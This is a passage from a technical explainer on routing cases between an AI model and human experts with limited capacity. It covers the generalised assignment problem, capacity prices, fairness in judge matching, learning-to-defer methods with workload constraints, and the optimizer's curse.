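If some cases take longer than others, the limits have to be in hours. Let $p_{ij}$ be the time that expert $j$ needs for case $i$, and let $T_j$ be the time that expert $j$ has. The limit on each expert becomes

$$\sum_i p_{ij}\, x_{ij} \le T_j.$$

This is the generalised assignment problem. Splitting cases can now appear to help. In the earlier choice between a one-hour case that saves 6 and a two-hour case that saves 10, with two hours available, the linear program takes all of the first case and half of the second, for a saving of 11. A reviewer has to take whole cases and can save at most 10.

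The generalised assignment problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Suppose two reviewers have four hours each and must take a set of cases that will need eight hours altogether. Checking whether this is possible means dividing the review times into two groups with equal totals, which is a well-known hard problem. If a model can take the remaining cases, a valid assignment always exists, but finding the best one is still NP-hard, even with a single reviewer. NP-hardness describes the worst instances, and many real ones are easier. For example, if there is one reviewer whose time is divided into five-minute units, a computer can quickly work out the best saving for each possible number of units.

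Shmoys and Tardos (1993), in *An approximation algorithm for the generalized assignment problem*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that works on every instance. Given a target cost $C$, it either proves that no assignment can cost at most $C$ while keeping every expert $j$ within the workload limit $T_j$, or finds an assignment that costs at most $C$ and gives each expert $j$ at most $2T_j$ of work.

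The algorithm first solves the linear program, leaving out any pairing in which one case would take longer than the expert's entire limit. It then removes the fractions in three steps:

1. For each expert, it sorts the cases from longest to shortest and divides the expert's fractions of them into slots. Each slot holds fractions that add up to one case, except perhaps the last.
2. It finds the cheapest way to match every whole case to one of the slots that contains part of it. The fractional solution already matches the cases to these slots at a cost of at most $C$, so there must be a whole-number matching that costs no more.
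3. It gives each case to the expert whose slot it matched.

Each slot receives at most one case. Because the cases are sorted from longest to shortest, no case in an expert's second slot takes longer than any case in the first, and so on down the list. The cases in the second and later slots therefore take no longer in total than the expert's original fractional workload, which was within the limit. Only the case in the first slot can push the expert over the limit, so the overrun is at most the length of the longest case the expert could receive. An expert with an eight-hour limit and no case longer than one hour would work at most nine hours, compared with sixteen under the general guarantee.

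Shmoys and Tardos give an example in which rounding causes a large overrun. Three reviewers with three hours each must handle one three-hour case and six one-hour cases. One possible solution to the linear program gives each reviewer two short cases and a third of the long one. Rounding keeps the short cases in place and gives the whole long case to one reviewer, who then has five hours of work. A better assignment would give the long case to one reviewer and three short cases to each of the others, so nobody would exceed three hours.

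Researchers probably can't improve the guarantee very much. Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos had already shown that, for the simpler problem of minimizing the busiest machine's workload, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a workload less than 1.5 times the best possible unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

If experts can't exceed their limits at all, the algorithm's result needs one more adjustment. Each overloaded expert keeps either the case in the first slot or all the other cases, whichever saves more, and the model takes the rest. Both options fit within the limit, and the better one keeps at least half the expert's saving. *A PTAS for the Multiple Knapsack Problem* notes that a guarantee of half the best total is implicit in Shmoys and Tardos's work. *Tight Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Separable Assignment Problems* later raised the guarantee to $1 - 1/e$,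 or about 63%.

Experts can often review cases faster if they accept more errors. Shmoys and Tardos extend their result, with the same guarantee, to jobs that can take any time within a range, where the cost rises linearly as the time gets shorter. The algorithm could then choose how long each expert should spend on each case, if someone had measured how much accuracy falls when experts hurry.

### Matching defendants to judges

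Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making*, used matching to decide which judge should hear each bail case. Their setting includes no model that can decide cases. Several cases come up in each round, and each judge can take at most one.

The researchers assume that every judge knows the true probability that a defendant will reoffend if released. A judge detains anyone whose probability is above a personal threshold, which is lower for harsher judges and can also depend on the defendant's race. Detaining a defendant whose probability is $p$ has a value of $p - c$, where $c$ is the cost of detention measured in crimes prevented. Releasing a defendant has a value of zero.

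Suppose that $c$ is 0.5, a harsh judge has a threshold of 0.3 and a lenient judge has a threshold of 0.7. One defendant has a 40% chance of reoffending and another has a 60% chance. If the harsh judge gets the 40% case, the harsh judge wrongly detains that defendant, with a value of −0.1, and the lenient judge wrongly releases the other. Swapping the cases gives a value of 0.1 and the same decisions as a single threshold of 0.5. Good matching can therefore correct for the judges' different thresholds without changing them.

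If the thresholds are known, this is an ordinary assignment problem. If they aren't, each decision provides information about them. For example, a judge who releases someone with a 40% chance of reoffending must have a threshold above 40% for that group. Valera and colleagues draw a random threshold for each judge from the values that are still plausible, weighted by their probability, and then find the best assignment for those thresholds. As a result, the system sometimes tries judges it knows little about. If it used a single best guess for each threshold instead, it could repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Valera and colleagues prove that the total loss from not knowing the thresholds grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

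The researchers also add fairness constraints. One version limits the difference between the release rates of two racial groups by setting a minimum and maximum number of releases for each group in each round. These constraints depend on combinations of judges and defendants, so the whole-number property no longer holds. They turn the task into bounded colour matching, in which every possible pairing has a colour and the solution can use only a limited number of pairings of each colour. According to *Bi-Criteria and Approximation Algorithms for Restricted Matchings* (2013), this problem is NP-complete even if no colour applies to more than two pairings.

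Valera and colleagues use an approximation algorithm that guarantees at least half of the best possible value. That guarantee may be too pessimistic when there are two racial groups. *Bi-Criteria and Approximation Algorithms for Restricted Matchings* describes earlier work on problems with a fixed number of limits. That work found solutions as close as desired to the best value, provided the limits could be exceeded by a similarly small fraction.

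The researchers tested their method on simulated cases and on records of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The news organisation ProPublica had collected the records, which include whether each person reoffended within two years. The researchers used a quarter of them to train a model that estimated the probability of reoffending, and divided the rest into 197 rounds of 20 cases. The data did not identify the judges, so the researchers invented 60 judges with randomly chosen thresholds. In one version, none of the judges treated the two racial groups differently. In another, half of them had a threshold that was 20% higher for one group.

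With unbiased judges, matching produced more valuable decisions than random assignment, whether the researchers measured value by the estimated probabilities or by who actually reoffended. It also reduced the difference between the groups' release rates. Both improvements remained when the system had to learn the judges' thresholds. When the thresholds varied more, there were fewer rounds in which no assignment could meet the fairness limit. The method could still meet the limit when half of the judges were biased.

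These results depend heavily on the invented judges. Real judges differ in how well they assess risk as well as in how harsh they are, and Valera and colleagues acknowledge that they left out differences in skill. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one referee objected that the method could meet its fairness target of equal release rates by sending defendants of one race to harsh judges and those of the other to lenient ones. In the final version, Valera and colleagues added that their method does not specify how to reduce the difference in release rates, so it may raise one group's rate and lower the other's.

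The same referee pointed out that there were three times as many judges as cases. Even with half the judges biased, there were 30 unbiased ones for the 20 cases in each round, so the system could avoid the biased judges completely once it had identified them. A court with 20 judges for 20 cases would have to use them all.

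## How scarcity changes which expert is best for a case

In the best assignment of the four cases, Ben gets case 1 even though Ana has a lower expected cost on it, because case 1 would use up Ana's only slot. A capacity price expresses the value of that slot as a number. Once every expert has the right capacity price, the organisation can again choose a decision-maker for each case separately.

### Deriving the prices

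Take the integer program for a batch, in which case $i$ costs $c_{ij}$ with decision-maker $j$ and expert $j$ can take at most $b_j$ cases. Suppose the organisation drops the limits but charges $\lambda_j \ge 0$ for every case that expert $j$ takes. The model is free, so $\lambda_0 = 0$. The organisation also gets a fixed refund of $\lambda_j b_j$ for each expert, whatever the assignment. The total is then

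$$\sum_i \sum_{j=0}^{J} (c_{ij} + \lambda_j)\, x_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_j b_j.$$

An assignment that respects the limits gives expert $j$ no more than $b_j$ cases, so the charges can't exceed the refund, and this total is at most the assignment's real cost. With no limits, the cases don't compete for slots, and the smallest possible total comes from making the cheapest choice on each case:

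$$g(\lambda) = \sum_i \min_j \,(c_{ij} + \lambda_j) \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_j b_j.$$

Whatever the prices, $g(\lambda)$ is therefore a lower bound on the cost of every valid assignment. The dual problem is to find the prices that make this bound as high as possible. In the example, prices of zero give a bound of 7, which is the cost of sending everything to Ana. Prices of 5 for Ana and 3 for Ben do much better:

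| Case | Model | Ana plus 5 | Ben plus 3 | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 5 | Ben |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 10 | Ana |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | Model |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 | Model |

The lowest entries add up to 20, and subtracting the refund of 8 gives a lower bound of 12. The assignment in the last column totals 12 and gives each reviewer one case, so it must be the best.

Prices that close the gap always exist when the limits are counts of cases. By the strong duality theorem, the highest lower bound equals the lowest cost of the linear program, and that program has a solution with no split cases. For the bound to equal the real cost, two things must be true. Every case must go to a decision-maker with the lowest sum of expected cost and price,

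$$r(i) \in \arg\min_{j} \,(c_{ij} + \lambda_j),$$

and the charges must equal the refund, so every expert with a price above zero must be full.

When the limits are in hours, the price is charged per hour. The same derivation still gives a lower bound, but a gap may remain between that bound and the result of the best assignment. In the earlier choice between a one-hour case that saves 6 and a two-hour case that saves 10, the longer case is worthwhile only if the price is at most 5 per hour, but the shorter case is kept out only if the price is at least 6. No price therefore leads to the best assignment, which takes only the longer case.

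### What another slot is worth

If Ana could take a second case, she could review cases 2 and 3 while Ben kept case 1, and the total cost would fall from 12 to 9. If Ben had the extra slot instead, he would take case 3 and the total would fall to 10. One more slot is therefore worth 3 with Ana and 2 with Ben, although their prices in the table are 5 and 3, respectively.

The figures differ because many sets of prices give the same assignment. Ana's price has to be at least 3 and Ben's at least 2, or case 3 would go to one of them instead of the model. Ana's price can't exceed 7, or case 2 would go to the model. It must also be at least 1 more than Ben's to keep case 1 with Ben, and at most 5 more to keep case 2 with Ana. Any pair of prices that meets these conditions works. *Computing Walrasian Equilibria* (2015) uses inequalities of this kind to describe the valid prices in a market, where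 buyers correspond to cases and goods to slots.

The lowest valid prices here are 3 and 2, and the highest are 7 and 6. According to *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (2013), the lowest price of an item is the benefit of adding another copy of it, and the highest is the harm from removing it. In this example, removing Ana reduces the best plan's savings from 15 to 8, and removing Ben reduces them to 9, so the losses of 7 and 6 match the highest prices. A manager considering paying for overtime should therefore use the lowest prices, and one deciding whether to cover an absence should use the highest.

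Even the lowest prices apply to only one change at a time. Giving each reviewer an extra slot would save 3 in total, not 5, because both slots are useful mainly for case 3.

*Walrasian equilibrium* (2025) uses a test by Mishra and Talman, under which prices are right exactly when no set of goods, here reviewer slots, has too many takers or too few. If Ana and Ben both cost 2, Ana is the best choice for cases 1, 2 and 3, so she has too many takers. If Ana costs 8 and Ben costs 7, only case 1 is worth the price of a reviewer, and one of the two slots goes unused.

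### The hidden assumption in choosing the most accurate expert

The claim that each case should go to the expert who is most accurate on it rests on a short argument:

1. The aim is to minimise the total expected cost of the decisions.
2. The total is the sum of the costs of the individual cases.
3. The most accurate expert on a case has the lowest expected cost on it.
4. Giving a case to an expert leaves the other cases with the same choice of experts.
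5. Choosing the most accurate expert for each case therefore minimises the total.

Higher accuracy doesn't always mean lower cost when some errors are worse than others, but using expected cost in place of accuracy fixes this. Scarcity invalidates step 4, which ignores the fact that time an expert spends on one case is unavailable for others. In the example, giving case 1 to Ana takes her away from case 2, which is why greedy assignment ended with a cost of 16 instead of 12.

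Wu and colleagues state this assumption in their proof of the unlimited rule, noting that the decision on one case doesn't affect the others. Their proof for agents with limited shares of the work uses the same step, but only after subtracting a penalty from each agent's expected reward. The resulting policy gives each case to the agent with the highest expected reward minus penalty, so the other cases affect the choice only through the penalties.

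### Comparative advantage

Economists explain trade between countries in a similar way. In 1817, David Ricardo argued that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is more productive at everything. The more productive country does best to concentrate on the goods in which its lead is greatest, because its labour is worth more there than in making anything else.

Ana is in the position of the more productive country. Comparing her with Ben, the price rule prefers Ana when

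$$c_{i,\text{Ben}} - c_{i,\text{Ana}} > \lambda_{\text{Ana}} - \lambda_{\text{Ben}}.$$

With prices of 5 and 3, her lead has to exceed 2, which it does only on case 2. Ricardo compared ratios of labour costs, but the comparison here uses differences in expected cost because every review takes exactly one slot. Wu and colleagues prove this result for two agents. The agent who can take a share $\alpha$ of the work should get the share $\alpha$ of cases on which their lead over the other agent is largest.

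Unlike a country, which can refuse a bad trade, a reviewer who is especially good at distressing cases may be given more of them, even if this leaves the reviewer worse off. In *Reforming Rotations*, Baron, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with data on child-maltreatment investigations in Michigan from 2008 to 2016, when investigators received cases by rotation, regardless of skill. They simulated assigning cases by relative performance while aiming to leave no investigator worse off. The simulated assignments reduced unnecessary foster placements by 14% and left fewer children in homes where maltreatment continued.

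A simpler scheme that fixed only the number of cases per investigator improved decisions even more, but it left 27% of investigators at least 10% worse off on the researchers' measure of how burdensome each found the work. Capacity prices based on case counts have the same weakness. Giving burdensome cases more weight in the limits would help, but Baron and colleagues found that investigators disagree substantially about which cases are burdensome, so a single set of weights wouldn't suit everyone.

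### Testing the rule on awkward situations

An expert who is best at everything gets the cases on which the other available experts are much worse. These needn't be the hardest cases. If Ana would be wrong 45% of the time on a very blurred scan and Ben 50%, her time is better spent on a clearer scan where she would be wrong 2% of the time and Ben 30%.

An expert with spare capacity has a price of zero. When Ben could take up to three cases and Ana one, he had a slot left over, so his price was zero, and a second slot for Ana would save only 1. If every expert has room to spare, all the prices are zero and each case goes to whoever has the lowest expected cost, as it would without limits. Wu and colleagues took two classifiers, each trained on medical images from a different hospital, and tested them on images from a third. Without limits, each would have received about half the images, so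 an even split came close to giving every image to the classifier that was better for it. Other splits added errors.

If the experts are identical and all of them are full, they must have the same shadow price, because otherwise every deferred case would go to the experts with the lowest one. The rule then defers a case when its saving exceeds this shared price, which is the threshold Okati and colleagues derived for interchangeable reviewers.

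Prices can't settle ties. At the lowest valid prices of 3 and 2, Ana and Ben tie for case 1, and all three decision-makers tie for case 3. If both cases went to Ana, she would have three. *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?* (2015) shows that in large markets, the excess demand for one good at the lowest valid prices can grow in proportion to the number of buyers, however they break ties without coordinating. Under a simple condition that rules out such examples, the excess is at most one buyer per good. Prices of 5 and 3 leave each case with a single best option, so they are better for running the rule, even though 3 and 2 are better for valuing an extra slot. If ties remain, the organisation has to use an assignment algorithm for the tied cases.

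Unless quotas are exact, an expert who is worse than the model on a case never gets it, because a price can only make the expert less attractive. An exact quota can require a negative price, which amounts to a subsidy for using the expert. For example, the quota of three that forced case 4 on Ben requires a price of −1 or lower for him.

### Rules for limits that hold on average

A deferral system often needs a rule for cases that nobody has seen yet, rather than for a fixed batch. The limit then applies to the average over all cases that might arrive. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, derive the best policy for one model and one human under such limits, including limits on human effort and unfairness.

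They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics. It concerns a test that has to detect as many true effects as possible while keeping its rate of false alarms under a limit. The best test compares how likely the data are under each hypothesis and applies a cut-off to the ratio. Charusaie and Samadi extend this from two choices to many. In deferral, the choices are the possible labels and "defer". Each choice has a vector entry $\psi_0$ for its contribution to accuracy and an entry $\psi_i$ for its use of limit $i$. The best policy picks the choice with the highest value of

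$$\psi_0(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{m} k_i\, \psi_i(x),$$

where $k_i$ is a fixed multiplier for each limit. If the only limit is on human reviews, deferring uses one unit and predicting a label uses none. The system therefore defers when the human's chance of being right exceeds that of the model's best label by more than $k$, which is a capacity price measured in accuracy. With a single limit, raising $k$ never increases its use, so a computer can find the right value easily. With several limits, their algorithm searches over combinations of multipliers.

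Sometimes the policy also has to be random. Charusaie and Samadi give an example in which the human is always right and the model is no better than a coin toss, so review improves expected accuracy by 50 percentage points on every case. A policy that defers cases when this gain exceeds a threshold will defer all of them if the threshold is below 50 points and none if it is higher. At exactly 50 points, all the cases tie, and breaking ties in the model's favour gives an error rate of 50%. If the human can review a fifth of the cases, deferring each case with probability 0.2 reduces the error rate to 40%.

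Randomness also avoids a computational problem. Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best non-random policy under a review budget is NP-hard when there are finitely many kinds of case. If one kind makes up 30% of cases and the budget is 20%, a non-random policy must defer all cases of that kind or none, so choosing which kinds to defer becomes a packing problem. A random policy can defer two-thirds of the cases of that kind. The problem doesn't arise when the budget is a simple limit on the number of cases deferred from a daily batch, because the organisation can treat two identical cases differently.

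The theory covers only one human, although the formula could handle a team by treating each expert as another choice with a separate limit. The main experiments tested fairness limits, not review budgets, so they provide little evidence about workload. One of them predicted income from US survey data and used a simulated human who was 85% accurate for white people and 60% accurate for everyone else.

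### Average limits and daily limits

A price that gives a team the right number of cases on average will often give it too many or too few on a particular day. Suppose a price is set so that, on average, 10% of 1,000 independent cases a day go to a team that can review 100. On about one day in six, the team will get 110 or more. The variation is proportionally larger for individuals. An analyst who should average 10 of the 1,000 cases will get 14 or more on about one day in seven.

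Strict limits prevent this, but they reduce the savings. Suppose that reviewing Monday's two cases would save 9 and 7, and reviewing Tuesday's would save 3 and 1. With a strict limit of one review a day, the team can save at most 9 + 3 = 12. If the limit is an average of one a day, the team can do both reviews on Monday and save 16. A single price of 5 produces this result. Under the strict limit, the price has to be between 7 and 9 on Monday and between 1 and 3 on Tuesday. An organisation that knows the whole day's batch can compute new prices every day. If it has to decide on cases as they arrive, it must estimate the prices or adjust them as it goes.

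In *Differentiating Through Dual Prices*, Haghi, Salmani and colleagues (2026) simulated applying long-run prices to people who arrive one at a time for scarce services such as housing assistance. Anyone assigned to a full service had to queue. One method estimated the benefit of each service from past data and then calculated prices from those estimates. On four of six datasets, it assigned people to the busiest service faster than places became available. In the worst case, the load reached 116% of capacity and the average wait was 39.5 times the interval between arrivals. A method that trained the estimates and prices together reduced the load to 99%, but people still waited 20 intervals on average, so staying within capacity on average doesn't guarantee that a place is free when someone needs it.

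### The objection that someone gets a worse reviewer

So far the only aim has been to reduce the total cost. Suppose each of the four cases concerns a different patient, who bears the expected cost of the decision. The model handles Patient 3's case at an expected cost of 6, although Ana could have reduced it to 3. This patient might reasonably object that the hospital had a better reviewer and assigned her to someone else.

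The obvious reply is that two of the four patients must go without a reviewer under any scheme. But a lottery would at least give everyone the same chance. Here are the expected costs if the hospital gives Ana one patient at random and Ben another:

| Patient | Lottery | Price rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.75 | 2 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 19.25 | 12 |

The price rule is better overall but worse for patient 3. A defender can argue that people who didn't know which patient they would be should prefer the price rule, because their average expected cost would be 3 instead of about 4.8. This argument is good if people's luck varies from one case to the next, but much weaker if cases like patient 3's come mostly from one group, because its members would lose every time.

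Another reply is that patient 3 has the weakest claim. Leaving patient 1 or 2 with the model would mean an expected cost of 10 or 9, so a hospital that cared only about the worst-off patient would choose the same assignment. With different numbers, the two rules can disagree. In the earlier example with one review for cases X and Y, the price rule chooses Y because the review helps more there. A rule that put the worst-off person first would choose X, where the model is more likely to be wrong. Calculating prices cannot resolve the moral question of whether a small benefit to someone badly off should outweigh a larger benefit to someone else.

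An organisation can limit the inequality by adding constraints, each with its own multiplier, as Charusaie and Samadi do. They also show that checking each decision-maker separately isn't enough. In one of their examples, a classifier and a human are each fair by a standard that compares two groups' rates of correct positive decisions, but combining them creates a gap of 50 percentage points between those rates. Constraints on group averages don't guarantee anything for an individual patient, and a guarantee for individuals isn't always possible. With Ana and Ben's two slots, the hospital couldn't keep everyone's expected cost at 5 or below, because the model's expected cost is above 5 on three of the four cases.

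In *Defying distance?*, Dahlstrand studied a Swedish online health service that in effect randomly assigned 200,000 patients to 150 doctors, which made it possible to compare the doctors' results. A revised version of the study estimates that matching high-risk patients with the doctors who were best at preventing emergency visits would reduce those visits by 4.4%. Trade-offs between medical outcomes were limited because doctors had different strengths and patients had different needs. But Dahlstrand finds that reallocating patients to improve efficiency affects equity.

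## Building workload limits into training or applying them afterwards

An organisation can build workload limits into training by teaching the deferral system to send each reviewer a target share of the cases. The finished system can then route each case independently of the others. Alternatively, the organisation can train models to predict expected costs, wait until it knows the day's cases and who is working, and then solve the assignment problem within the workload limits. Alves and colleagues use this second design for fraud alerts.

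Building workload limits into training suits a service that must route every case immediately, but the workload targets hold only on average. Applying the limits after training can meet every daily limit exactly, but it needs a batch of cases and a cost estimate for every reviewer on every case.

Both designs need evidence of what each reviewer is good at. In the standard form of learning to defer, every expert labels every training case, so 50 analysts and 10,000 cases would require 500,000 reviews. But an organisation's records usually contain only one review per case. It can train on incomplete labels or choose carefully which labels to request. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) took the second approach and matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert queries.

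### Training with missing labels and workload targets

Nguyen and colleagues do this with a mixture of experts made up of the human experts and an AI classifier. A component called a gate takes each case as input and divides a total probability of 1 among them. For each human, a neural network learns to predict the labels that person would give.

Two things are unknown for each training case: who should decide it, and what the experts who never saw it would have answered. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard method for training with unknowns like these. It alternates between an E-step, which estimates the unknowns using the current model, and an M-step, which updates the model as if those estimates were data. With the workload limits added, each round goes as follows:

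1. For each expert who did not label a case, the system estimates how likely that expert was to give each possible label.
2. It multiplies the gate's probability for each decision-maker by that decision-maker's chance of giving the correct answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the gate gives Ana 0.5, Ben 0.3 and the classifier 0.2, and their chances of being right are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the new probabilities are about 0.65, 0.26 and 0.09.
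3. It adjusts these probabilities to meet the workload limits.
4. It trains the gate to reproduce the adjusted probabilities, the experts' networks on their real and estimated labels, and the classifier on the correct answers.

In the third step, let $q_{ij}$ be the probability of giving case $i$ to decision-maker $j$. The system looks for new probabilities $\tilde q_{ij}$ that are as close as possible to the old ones while keeping each decision-maker's average share between a minimum and a maximum:

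$$l_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde q_{ij} \;\le\; u_j.$$

Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The solution has the form

$$\tilde q_{ij} \propto q_{ij}\, e^{-\mu_j},$$

where $\mu_j$ is positive for a decision-maker who would otherwise get too much work and negative for one who would get too little. It is a capacity price on a logarithmic scale.

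Suppose Ana and Ben are the only decision-makers for two cases, and Ana's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, so her average share is 0.75. To reduce it to 0.5, the system multiplies her odds on both cases by about 0.27, which lowers her probabilities to 0.71 and 0.29. Ana is still more likely to get the first case, but Ben is now more likely to get the second. The M-step trains the gate on these adjusted probabilities, so the finished system applies the workload adjustments without calculating them.

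### Did the limits hold on new cases?

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on one dataset with simulated experts and three with real annotators, after deleting some of the experts' labels. They compared it with a naive method, which redraws the expert until it gets one who labelled the case, and with MixMatch and FixMatch, which fill in the missing labels before ordinary training. The scores below are areas under the curve of accuracy against the classifier's share of the cases, multiplied by 100, which amount to average accuracy as that share goes from none to all.

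| Dataset | Human experts | Labels missing | EM method | Best alternative | No labels missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday photographs) | 2, simulated | 70% | 71.2 | 67.7 | 75.4 |
| Chaoyang (colon tissue) | 2 | 50% | 90.0 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| MiceBone (microscope images) | 8 | 50% | 83.7 | 82.2 | 79.6 |

The EM method beat the alternatives in every comparison with missing labels, though by less than four points. On the two medical datasets in the table, it did better with half of the labels missing than with all of them present. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this mainly to experts whose accuracy differed between the training and test images.

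To test the workload limits, they asked for equal work among the pathologists in the Chaoyang data. The adjusted probabilities meet the targets in training by construction, but the gate only learns to imitate them. On the test images, the shares were:

| Decision-maker | Target (two pathologists) | Actual | Target (three pathologists) | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist 1 | 25% | 24.9% | 25% | 26.5% |
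| Pathologist 2 | 25% | 20.4% | 25% | 23.1% |
| Pathologist 3 | – | – | 25% | 26.4% |
| Classifier | 50% | 54.7% | 25% | 24.1% |

These shares are close enough for long-run planning, but they would exceed a strict cap. With 2,139 test images, Pathologist 1 in the larger team would have been about 31 images over the limit.

Without limits on individual workloads, the third pathologist, who was 99% accurate, received 46% of the images. Balancing the work reduced the system's accuracy from 97.4% to 96.4%, and from 90.1% to 89.7% in the smaller team. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the small gain in accuracy from leaving the work unbalanced may not justify overworking the best expert. The 99% figure probably overstates that pathologist's accuracy, because the correct answer was the majority vote of the same three pathologists.

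The system enforces the limits separately on each batch of training images, and the batch size affected accuracy. With 30% of labels missing, the score was 87.6 for batches of 20 images and 90.5 for batches of 100. A small batch may contain many images that suit one pathologist, and the system then has to assign some of them elsewhere to stay within the limits.

### Limiting only the model's share

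In *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues control one number, coverage, which is the share of cases that the AI decides alone. Their gate has more options than the EM method's. It can choose the AI alone, any one expert alone, or the AI's answer combined with one expert's, which makes seven options for a team of three experts.

The method doesn't need known correct answers for training. An existing tool, CROWDLAB, combines the experts' labels and the classifier's predictions into a consensus label with a confidence score, and the researchers keep the cases with confidence above 0.5. They then train the whole system to minimise the average loss of the options, weighted by the gate's probabilities. Because experts are usually more accurate than the AI, this alone would send nearly everything to people. The researchers therefore add a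 penalty,

$$\beta_k \left[\max\!\left(0,\; \varepsilon - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{\mathrm{AI}}(x_i)\right)\right]^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the target coverage and $g_{\mathrm{AI}}(x_i)$ is the gate's probability of using the AI alone on case $i$. The penalty is zero once average coverage reaches the target. Its weight $\beta_k$ increases with each training round $k$, so the system learns mainly to be accurate at first and the target becomes more important later.

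The growing weight addresses a problem that Nguyen and colleagues had with a fixed weight. When they aimed for 20% coverage on CIFAR-100, a weight of 1 gave the classifier no cases and a weight of 50 gave it all of them. They searched between these values but found no weight that met the target.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with three single-expert and two multi-expert methods on six datasets, one of them in two versions. They added the same coverage constraint to every competitor. Their method had the highest area under the accuracy curve each time, beating the best competitor by 7.7 points on CIFAR-100 with simulated experts and by 1.0 to 2.8 points with real annotators.

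Some of this lead came from combining answers. When the researchers removed the combined options, the score on Galaxy Zoo, a set of galaxy images with simulated experts, fell from 93.6 to 92.4, level with the existing method for deferring to several experts. On MiceBone, it fell from 85.3 to 84.1, still ahead of the competing methods.

In the published version, Zhang and colleagues report that the gate's average probability for the AI matched the target coverage on the Galaxy Zoo test images. This does not guarantee that the AI received the target share of cases, because the system gives each case to the option with the highest probability. If the gate assigned a probability of 0.4 to the AI and 0.6 to one expert on every case, the average would meet a 40% target, but the expert would receive every case. The average and the AI's actual share will be close if the gate puts nearly all the probability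 on one option in most cases, as it does in several of the paper's examples.

Both research teams criticise the usual alternative, which is to rank all the test cases by deferral score and choose a cut-off that gives the desired coverage. They object that a system in use can't rank cases it hasn't received yet. This is a good objection when each case needs an immediate answer, but a team that receives cases in daily batches can rank each batch. Their other criticism, that a system trained for one workload may be a poor choice for another, is harder to avoid. Zhang and colleagues found that a system trained for 60% coverage and one trained for 20% had quite different accuracy curves when they moved the cut-off after training.

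### When someone leaves or capacity changes

When workload limits are applied at decision time, an absence is easy to handle. The organisation sets the missing expert's capacity to zero and solves the assignment problem again, with no retraining, because the cost estimates for everyone else remain valid. If Ana is away, the best plan for the four cases gives case 1 to Ben.

A gate trained to meet fixed targets still assigns probability to an expert who is absent. The organisation could remove that expert and rescale the remaining probabilities, but the others could then exceed their limits. In the three-pathologist example, if the absent person's quarter of the work were spread evenly over the remaining decision-makers, each would have a third. Retraining the gate for the eight MiceBone annotators took Nguyen and colleagues about 13 hours on a graphics processor.

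The formula for the adjusted probabilities suggests a simpler repair. The workload adjustment multiplies each expert's odds by a factor that is the same for every case, so the organisation could keep the gate unchanged and calculate new factors from a recent batch. The trained system would then apply its workload limits at decision time. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this repair, and it would work less well if training had left the classifier weak on the cases that the absent expert used to take.

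A new reviewer is a problem for both designs because there is no evidence about that person yet. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a deferral method that needs no training and doesn't depend on particular experts. Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, let the pool of experts change while the system learns from the answers it receives. They prove that the total loss from learning grows more slowly than the number of cases, so the average per case shrinks towards zero. Their upper bound on this loss rises with the number of different experts who have appeared, so the guarantee is weaker when staff turnover is high.

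### How assignment amplifies estimation errors

The assignment examples so far have used the true expected costs. In practice these costs are estimates, and solving for the best plan tends to select assignments whose costs have been underestimated.

In the four-case example, suppose the system estimates Ana's saving on case 3 at 8, when it is really 3, and every other estimate is right:

| Plan | Estimated saving | Real saving |
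|---|---|---|
| Ana takes case 2, Ben takes case 1 | 7 + 8 = 15 | 15 |
| Ana takes case 3, Ben takes case 1 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 3 + 8 = 11 |

The system chooses the second plan, which has an estimated saving of 16 but actually saves 11, although a saving of 15 was available. An equally large underestimate would have done no harm, because the first plan would still rank highest with an estimate of −2 for case 3. Underestimates matter when they cause the system to pass over a good choice. If the estimate of Ana's saving on case 2 fell below 3, the system would choose a plan that saves 11, but the estimated saving would also be only 11.

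The promise is too high on average even if each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Let $S(P)$ be the real saving from plan $P$ and $\hat S(P)$ an unbiased estimate of it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_P \hat S(P)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_P \mathbb{E}\big[\hat S(P)\big] \;=\; \max_P S(P).$$

The left side is the average value predicted for the chosen plan, and no plan can achieve more than the right side. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias, usually called the optimizer's curse. The bias grows with the number of options. Suppose every expert would save 5 on a case, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate averages about 6.1 with two experts, 8.1 with ten and 9.5 with fifty.

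The MiceBone data contain a likely example. With no labels missing, an ordinary deferral system without workload limits preferred the annotator with the highest training accuracy, 86.59%. That annotator was 84.45% accurate on the test images and ranked fifth of eight. The best annotator on the test images had been only 0.05 percentage points behind in training. Balancing the workload improved overall accuracy because the system relied less heavily on one uncertain estimate.

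However, many errors don't change the plan. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, describes the possible cost estimates as a space divided into regions, each with its own best decision. An error matters only if it moves the estimate into another region. For Ana's saving on case 3, the boundary is 7, and any estimate below that gives the right plan.

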